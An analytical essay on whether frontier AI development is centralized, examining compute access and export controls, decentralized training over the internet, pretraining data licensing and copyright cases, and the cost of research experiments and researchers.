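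Labs sometimes rent capacity to each other, though this does not necessarily help new labs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI-built data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. This moved capacity from the smallest of the five labs to a larger one with more customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year, which helped it pay for more compute to serve more customers. A new lab has to raise the money from investors before it has any such revenue.

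Building a data centre avoids the rental market but requires electricity. In the United States, a typical new power plant waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, according to figures that Akimitsu cites. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. The queue applies to power plants, not data centres, so a builder can save time by finding existing plants with power to spare. This is harder for larger sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, as saying that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take some work.

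Large companies can get around the limit by building several smaller data centres near available power and training one model across all of them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have trained several frontier models this way, including Google's Gemini. This helps companies that can afford several data centres keep growing, but it doesn't help anyone who can't afford even one.

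Chinese labs also face American export controls, which have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing licence applications to sell China chips of the Nvidia H200's class case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but by November it had stopped shipping them despite having US approval (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). A lab that had planned its next model around those chips would have had to find others.

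Renting chips abroad has also become harder for Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, fewer than the 1,024 that Ai2 used to train its 32-billion-parameter model. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

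The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence, while Microsoft or Google may not have to when building in the same city. The government says it requires the licences because chips might end up in China. The rule will probably also increase the share of chips in those countries owned by the companies that already own most of the world's supply.

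### Training over the internet

More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading labs, and some of it sits idle. If thousands of owners could pool their chips over the internet, they could train a large model without a large data centre. Several groups are trying to do this, and their progress is the best reason to doubt that compute will stay centralized.

The main difficulty is communication. Each site usually has a copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. The sites then exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers indicating how to adjust each parameter, before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Training requires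 about 235,000 exchanges, so the sites would spend some 5,000 years sending data.

One solution is to communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site takes many training steps on its own before the sites combine their changes. In its developers' tests, taking up to 500 steps between exchanges reduced performance only slightly. Another solution is to send less data each time, by rounding the numbers or leaving out the small ones. Each site keeps track of what it left out and adds it to later messages, so small changes still have an effect once they build up.

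In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used both approaches to train a model of 72 billion parameters. Each site took 30 steps between exchanges. It then divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for a number's value and 12 for its position. This reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Because the sites also communicated a thirtieth as often, each sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years for DeepSeek V3 to a little over one.

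Pooling chips this way makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one in a single data centre. Strangers may also send useless or harmful updates. In the Covenant run, a validator tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions, and selected which to include.

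The Covenant model is about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It did better on two of seven tests and worse on five, after training on about half as much text. Taking part required at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 20 H100s, so small data centres could join the run but people with a gaming computer could not. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes a run that was open to people with gaming computers. Each machine held only part of the model, so it needed less memory. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer chips, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 system.

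These runs are still small compared with frontier runs. By the usual rule of thumb, Covenant's pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and Lidin and colleagues describe it as the largest run of its kind. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet in 2025, took about 2.9 × 10²³. The K2 Team's flagship took about four times as many operations as Covenant. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest frontier runs, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest internet runs.

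Epoch AI finds that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but the supply of chips is doubtful. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had enough capacity at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar in scale to GPT-4. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could support a frontier run. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and the owner of an idle AI chip can already earn money by renting it to a lab. Epoch AI concludes that much larger internet runs are technically feasible but unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

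Training over the internet may be more useful for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating attempts at practice tasks. Machines can generate these attempts separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to train its INTELLECT-2 model this way, starting from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

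### How little the owners can hide

A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide because it needs permits and a grid connection, and its buildings are visible from space. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permit records to track the location, power capacity and construction schedule of AI data centres. Publicly traded cloud companies and chipmakers also report their spending and sales. Tracking would become harder if frontier training moved to many small sites. Some people quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* worry that governments would then no longer know who has the chips.

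Compute rates low for closure because outsiders know roughly who has it, and knowing more would not get them any. Labs rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, and Google and Meta do not publish how much compute their AI labs receive, but these details are of little use to a competitor. TSMC and ASML guard manufacturing knowledge that would be far more valuable to a rival, but a lab can use the finished chips without it.

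## Pretraining data

Any number of labs can train on the same web page, so text is not scarce in the way chips are. Much of the raw text is public, but labs usually keep secret how they filter it and how much weight they give each source.

### Crawling

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. The large labs run their own, but a newcomer doesn't need one to start, because the non-profit Common Crawl gives away its archive of the web. Labs disclose the names of their crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but rarely disclose what those crawlers have saved.

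Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public corpora, counting text as restricted if its site completely barred at least one AI organization's crawler. As *terms.txt* (2026) summarizes the results, restrictions covered almost none of the tokens in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later, including more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, one of the three corpora. The robots.txt figures overstate what any single lab would lose by complying, because they include sites that barred only other organizations' crawlers.

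News publishers account for much of the resistance to AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Startups mostly want crawlers to find them. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi et al., 2026) found that only 18 of 569 startup websites (3.2%) blocked an AI training crawler in October 2026. Open text is therefore becoming scarcer mainly on sites that professionals write and update.

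A robots.txt file is only a request, and Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment in which crawlers obeyed less often as the instructions became stricter. Some sites also refuse connections from crawlers, which is harder to ignore. Labs that comply seem to lose little model performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the restricted text and found no significant difference. But its models were small, and a gap may emerge as more sites opt out.

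The restrictions affect newcomers more than established labs. A lab that crawled a site in 2022 can keep its copy even if the site later blocks crawlers, though *Apertus* (2025) voluntarily applied later opt-outs to text collected earlier. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5% of sites barred the crawler for Common Crawl's free archive, while 4.0% barred Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search results. Sites can refuse some AI uses of their pages through a separate Google setting, but Googlebot still visits sites that use it.

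### Licences and scanned books

Some publishers that bar crawlers will sell access. The same study of crawler restrictions found news outlets that barred all the popular AI crawlers except one, which belonged to a company that had a licensing agreement with them. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, and reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. These prices also cover uses other than training, such as displaying articles in a chatbot's answers.

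Such licences are cheap for a frontier lab. Sixty million dollars is about half a percent of what it cost in 2025 to rent a million H100-equivalents for a year, but about 22 times what Ai2 spent on training and evaluating its 32-billion-parameter model. A publisher can therefore shut out non-profits by charging every buyer the same price, even without an exclusive contract. Licensing a whole corpus would be expensive even for the leading labs. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote the pretraining text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

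Labs can also buy books and scan them. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in a lawsuit brought by authors that this was lawful. Open projects mostly rely on out-of-copyright books that libraries and the Internet Archive have already scanned. Buying and scanning newer books takes money but no rare skill, so many companies could do it. Labs rarely publish lists of the books they have used.

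### Copyright liability

Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. Judge Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that the company had wrongfully acquired these copies, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

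*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts Anthropic's payment at about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, before costs and fees. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the works. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, so Anthropic could in theory have lost $72 billion. The settlement covers only the copying of those works before 25 August 2025. Authors can still sue over text the models produce and over anything Anthropic has done since. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals, two of them by law firms seeking fees, and separate lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who had opted out.

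Anthropic's $1.5 billion liability equaled about 18 days of revenue at its early 2026 sales rate. The same liability would have bankrupted a small lab.

Other developers still don't know what they may copy. The American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the first three rulings (Contreras, 2026). The table adds later developments.

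| Case | Finding on fair use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Training a rival legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' case summaries was not fair use | Upheld on appeal, September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books was not | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Such training is usually not fair use, but Meta won because the authors argued their case poorly | Trial scheduled on other issues in July 2026 |
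| New York Times v. OpenAI | None yet | Awaiting a ruling in early November 2026 |

The Ross decision is the first by a US appeals court on AI training, but Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the case did not involve generative AI. Ross also used the summaries to build a direct competitor, so its position is weaker than that of most chatbot developers.

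The New York Times case could matter more. The news publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, and the US government has sided with OpenAI on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). At $3,000 each, those works would cost $32 billion, though a court might value a news article at far less than a book. An American ruling for OpenAI would not settle the question in other countries. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025*, a Munich court held OpenAI liable that month in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians.

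Legal risk gives labs a reason to hide their sources. If a lab publishes its corpus, any author can search it for their own work and use the result as evidence. If the corpus is secret, authors who suspect their work was used have to sue to get that evidence. Publishing a corpus can itself infringe copyright by distributing copies of the text, a risk that a closed lab using the same books avoids. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright complaints forced hosts to take down the Pile, an early public corpus. If OpenAI wins on fair use, labs will have less to fear from disclosure, but they will still have competitive reasons to keep their data secret.

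### Filtering and mixing

Raw web text contains menus, spam and many copies of the same page. Kandpal and colleagues published each step they took to clean the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed and public-domain text. They used small classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to remove toxic passages, non-English text and the worst web pages. They used another filter to discard badly scanned documents, and simple rules to replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders.

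The team then removed duplicates, which make models perform worse and memorize more. It broke each document into overlapping runs of 20 words or word pieces and treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of those runs. Free software automates most of this, so a university can do it too.

Choosing the mixture is harder, because the largest sources are not always the best. Patents are the second-largest source in the Common Pile, but they are repetitive and oddly worded. The Common Pile trained a separate small model on 28 billion tokens from each large source and measured how well it performed. It gave more weight to sources that produced better models, and it repeated small sources about six times if it assumed they were good. It set the final weights by judgment after an automatic method did no better.

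These tests are cheap. Each run trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and took about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved, that is about 11 days on one H100, or roughly $400 at 2025 contract prices, so thirty runs would cost about $12,000. But a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one, and checking this takes far more compute. Frontier labs can afford many more of these checks than a university can.

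A data mixture is valuable to rivals because it reflects the results of the tests used to choose it. They could apply it immediately to web pages they already have, but they cannot work it out from a chatbot's answers. Frontier labs therefore disclose very little about their pretraining data, apart from any summaries the law requires. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, notes that even dataset sizes are undisclosed for several of the largest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

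Outsiders have still managed to build good mixtures. Newcomers can start from the K2 Team's published pretraining data or Ai2's 9-trillion-token pool, both already tested. Olmo 3 also came close to a similar-sized Qwen model while training on far fewer tokens, so Alibaba's undisclosed mixture did not give Qwen a decisive lead. Pretraining data therefore rates medium for closure. The rating would be high if the leading labs' mixtures turned out to be much better than the public ones, but outsiders can't check this directly.

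### Openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile to find out whether a developer could train a good model without unlicensed text. The dataset draws on 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. Earlier collections of this kind were smaller or, like the 7.4-terabyte Common Corpus, contained much less English.

Checking the licences took a lot of work. People often repost copyrighted material under a licence they have no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. To avoid it, the team chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed only their openly licensed videos, of which there were 1.1 million. It also checked the 1,000 largest web domains in its sample by hand and kept only those where every page had an open licence. A corpus's own licence doesn't cover the documents inside it, so it can't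 replace these checks. Many well-known "open" corpora, including Dolma and FineWeb, contain copyrighted pages.

To compare corpora, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on each. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed collections in every test. The model trained on FineWeb, which is made of ordinary web pages, beat the Common Pile model on most tests but did worse on academic knowledge. The Common Pile model was weaker on everyday common sense, possibly because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

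The team then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens, respectively. The first beat models of the same size and amount of training, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at code. The second performed about as well as Llama 2. Both trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on most tests, but Qwen3 8B had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from licensing.

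Openly licensed text is good enough to train on, but there isn't much of it. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. At that rate, matching the K2 flagship's 15.1 trillion tokens would take about 120 passes over those sources, and a model learns less from each repetition. A frontier lab using only openly licensed text would need a much larger supply.

### Synthetic text

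Labs can make up part of a data shortage with synthetic text, and the compute required depends on the model that writes it. A model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 20 billion operations per token, so writing 10 trillion tokens, as many as the K2 Team generated, would take 2 × 10²³ operations. This is about a tenth of the operations used to pretrain the K2 flagship. The share of chip time would be higher, since generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Synthetic text therefore helps most if a lab already has plenty of chips.

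Stanford HAI reports that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pretraining, but that improving data quality is showing promise. Its example is Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests. Stanford HAI goes too far in attributing this to pruning, deduplication and curation alone, because Ai2 also gave the model extensive post-training. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Olmo scored 78.1%, while the other models in Stanford HAI's chart scored between 91.3% and 95.7%. Careful curation helps a small developer get more out of its compute, but it has not been enough to match frontier models.

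Synthetic text does not remove the copyright problem either. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile because courts have not settled whether developers can freely license text generated by a model trained on unlicensed work.

### Whether data protects the leading labs

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) calls the leading labs' advantage in pretraining data largely illusory. According to Grogan, most of the data consists of web pages, digitized books and public code, which are available to any team willing to process them, and labs lack clear legal title to much of it. Grogan argues that any data advantage the labs do have comes from what they collect from customers once a model is in use.

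Chinese labs, Mistral and several non-profits have all assembled corpora of trillions of tokens. Their models differ from the leading ones in compute and post-training as well as data. How close Moonshot and Z.ai came to the frontier suggests that private text is not essential.

The opposing view is that pretraining data will be harder to collect from now on than it was in the past. Publishers are closing their sites to crawlers and selling access, and labs that copied books freely a few years ago now face lawsuits for it. A newcomer would have to pay for material that its rivals took for free. Some platforms also belong to the labs' parent companies. Google owns YouTube, whereas Kandpal and colleagues could use only the small part that carried an open licence.

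New restrictions on text matter only as much as that text would improve a model. The small experiments on complying with robots.txt suggest that the effect on general ability is slight. It may be greater for recent news, which old archives lack, and for specialist subjects that few sites cover. Pretraining data rates low for centralization because more than ten organizations can assemble a competitive corpus. The rating could rise to medium if courts required licences for training, because a lab would then need enough money to license trillions of tokens before it had any customers.

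## Experiments and the people who run them

A lab with chips and data still has to run experiments to learn how best to use them, and experiments take both compute and researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that compute is of no use without ideas worth testing. Many organizations can test an idea on a small model, but far fewer can find out whether it still works on a large one.

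### From a small trial to a full run

A researcher with a new idea first tries it on a small model. If the idea helps, the team runs a scaling test, in which it trains a series of larger models with and without the change and extends the trend to predict the effect at full size. The lab uses the idea in a full training run only if the prediction looks good, because a mistake could waste months of work by tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic has a team for this called Science of Scaling, which tries to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

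The tests can easily cost more than the run they prepare for. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full run costs $100 million and a small trial costs $10,000. A thousand trials cost $10 million. Testing 50 promising ideas in two larger runs each, one at $100,000 and one at $1 million, adds $55 million. Testing the best five at a tenth of full scale adds another $50 million. The lab has spent $115 million before the full run begins.

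Real budgets are even more lopsided. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three labs spent on the final runs for their released models.

| Lab | Period | Research and development (R&D) compute | Share for final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
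| Z.ai (Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Besides experiments, the last column includes synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on all this as Z.ai did and 41 times as much as MiniMax did.

The percentages are rough. Epoch AI derived OpenAI's total from press reports of documents for investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two, so it doubled the $1 billion. The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. That comes to between $130 million and $1.2 billion, and even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the total.

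MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so their totals are more certain. MiniMax's higher share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

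Research compute costs labs more than their researchers do. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion on research and training compute, $2.7 billion on serving customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much.

These budgets are growing quickly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That is about as much as the company's total spending in 2025, though the 2026 figure includes the cost of serving many more customers.

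### How much progress compute buys

Ryan Greenblatt offers a simple formula for the rate at which a lab improves its methods, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how fast the research staff work, and C is the compute they have for experiments. Economists call this kind of formula a production function. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, while doubling only one raises it by less. With ten times the compute and the same staff, a lab progresses about 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45).

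The exponents are Greenblatt's own guess, meant for changes of less than 30-fold. Greenblatt also finds compute exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which would give 2.0 or 5.0 times the progress for ten times the compute. The formula covers only improvements in methods, which Greenblatt thinks account for about two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs accounting for the rest. A lab that improved its methods 2.8 times as fast without speeding up the growth of its training runs would therefore progress about 2.2 times as fast overall.

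Talented staff can make up for missing compute only to a point. By this formula, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute would need researchers who worked 6.6 times as fast. They would need to work only 2.7 times as fast if the compute exponent were 0.3, but more than 200 times as fast if it were 0.7, which is far outside the range the formula is meant for. Hiring more researchers to work in parallel adds much less than having the same researchers work faster. AI systems that do research could raise L, but running them also takes chips.

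Other evidence suggests that labour matters more. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a similar formula to data from five decades of AI research and finds an exponent of 0.2 for compute, so ten times the compute yields only 1.6 times the progress. For most of that period, though, researchers were not training models that cost millions of dollars, so the estimate may understate how much compute matters now.

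Compute may matter more partly because the experiments themselves have to grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) proposes counting the near-frontier experiments a lab can run by dividing its research compute by the compute of one frontier training run. A lab with nine times the compute of a frontier run can run nine full-scale experiments, or 900 at a hundredth of the scale, which also count if their results carry over to large models. If frontier runs then grow tenfold, the same research compute is enough for only a tenth as many experiments. A university with a fixed supply of chips can therefore run fewer relevant experiments every year as frontier runs grow.

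The paper tested this idea on data from four labs between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labour appeared to be good substitutes when the paper measured research compute as a total, but complements when it counted near-frontier experiments, with a shortage of one limiting the value of the other. Four labs are too few to settle which result is right.

A lab's own compute is also growing. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, applies Greenblatt's formula to compute that triples every year and finds that this growth alone increases research input about 1.6-fold a year. A group whose compute stayed the same would fall behind at that rate even if its researchers were equally good.

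### Cheap ideas that pay off at scale

Many useful ideas have taken little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A similar share would have been possible with no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments for nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations. Some of these nine innovations were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers can check without a long training run.

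Training the Transformer and the comparison models in its paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Its inventors at Google used one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could do the same work in about a day and a half at the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3.

However, innovation is becoming more expensive. Among ideas that took a significant amount of computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. Renting that many chips for a year would cost $11 million to $14 million at 2025 prices, which a well-funded non-profit could afford but most university groups could not.

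Barnett's figures also leave out much of the expense. They include only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts, and they often miss later work that confirmed an idea on large models. They don't cover post-training or innovations that closed labs kept secret.

The cost of developing a method is different from the benefit of using it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture, gave a factor of 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for changes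 they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76.

The team then trained both architectures at several sizes and found that the gap between them widened with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the team estimated that better methods had saved a factor of 3,360:

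| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Other changes | 2.6× |

The gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total. Both save more compute as models grow, so the labs with the largest budgets have gained the most from better methods.

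The factor of 3,360 is extrapolated a long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the trend would change it considerably. The earlier estimate was 6.5 times larger, and better data could be one reason for the difference. Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms, and warns that some estimates could be off by close to a factor of ten. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern, as it also separates innovations that help disproportionately at high compute from those that help at any scale.

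Barnett's findings are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. For example, a small team could invent the Transformer on eight chips, but a frontier lab gets far more out of it than a university does. A small group can therefore make advances that help build frontier models, even if it can't build one itself, and if it publishes them, its largest rivals benefit most.

Scale can also affect which ideas people discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that mainly helps large models may show little benefit in a small trial, or even make the small model worse. A group without the compute to test the method at larger scales would probably abandon it.

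*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods have favoured large scale but suggests that labs may have developed such methods because they were scaling up and needed them. If so, researchers with less compute who looked for methods suited to small budgets might find plenty. Barnett likewise expects that scarcity would push researchers towards ideas that take fewer resources to develop. Such methods would improve small models, but they would help a small lab catch up only if they helped the large labs less.

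### Whether labs with less compute can out-innovate the leaders

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not overtake them by finding better methods. The leaders can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers, and some methods work best at a scale only the leaders can afford. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

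The historical evidence is weaker than the rest of the argument. The original Transformer experiments needed only eight chips, so Google's advantage may have been the people it employed. Scaling laws are a better example of research that depends on computing power, because finding them requires training models at many sizes.

A shortage of compute can also help innovation, because it gives a lab more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while a leader may stick to proven methods because a failed run would cost so much. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, five came from DeepSeek, though developers tend to cite their own work more than other people's.

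DeepSeek's record shows that a lab can do important research without the largest budget, but not that it can do so faster than the leaders. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore reasonable for labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute, though a smaller gap would be easier to overcome.

Experiments rate medium for centralization. The five US labs with the most compute can test ideas at frontier scale, and four Chinese labs (Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek) can run enough experiments to stay fairly close. The rating would rise to high if the cost of large experiments grew much faster than the Chinese labs' budgets.

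### Pay and the move to industry

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American labs still pay about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI suspects this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. The richest labs also pay very large sums for a few leading researchers, often hiring them from competitors.

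For a newcomer, salaries are still a smaller obstacle than chips. At 2025 prices, $350,000 would rent only 25 to 31 H100s for a year. A university that matched a junior researcher's salary at OpenAI would need much more money for that person's experiments.

Universities began losing AI researchers to industry well before ChatGPT. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* summarizes a 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which found that the share of new AI PhDs who went to work for companies rose from 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. In the life sciences, the share was only 30% to 40%. Companies also hired eight times as many AI faculty away from US computer science departments as they had in 2006.

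Companies came to dominate large-model development far more than research publishing. They built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. By comparison, 38% of papers at the ten leading conferences in 2020 had an author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Academics still published plenty of ideas but lacked the means to try them on large models. In Canada, for example, the national computing platform could meet only about 20% of academic demand for AI chips.

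In some other fields, universities can concentrate on basic research and leave the expensive work to companies. In the drug industry, for example, academics identify new targets and companies run the clinical trials. In *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood quotes Thompson as saying that AI work is harder to divide this way, because researchers have to build new functions on top of an entire existing model. An academic who wants to improve a frontier model therefore needs access to one.

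The departures also affect students, because much of the knowledge about running large experiments is unwritten and students learn it by working with someone who has it. When the people who have this knowledge work at a few companies, it stays there unless they move to another lab.

### What outsiders learn about the experiments

Labs are starting to disclose more about the resources behind their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how the company allocates its compute among the things it will report. Such figures help outsiders judge how fast a lab is moving, but they don't show which ideas worked.

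Labs guard the results much more closely. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

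Failed experiments are especially easy to hide. A finished model may contain clues to the methods its developer chose, but almost none to those it tried and rejected. A rival that doesn't know which ideas stop working at large scale has to repeat the tests, which could take a great deal of compute.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that labs behind the frontier avoid some of this expense. Labs that can learn what works from the leaders should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is similar to OpenAI's, and both MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their R&D compute on other things. Three labs are not enough to show how much the leaders' secrecy costs their rivals.

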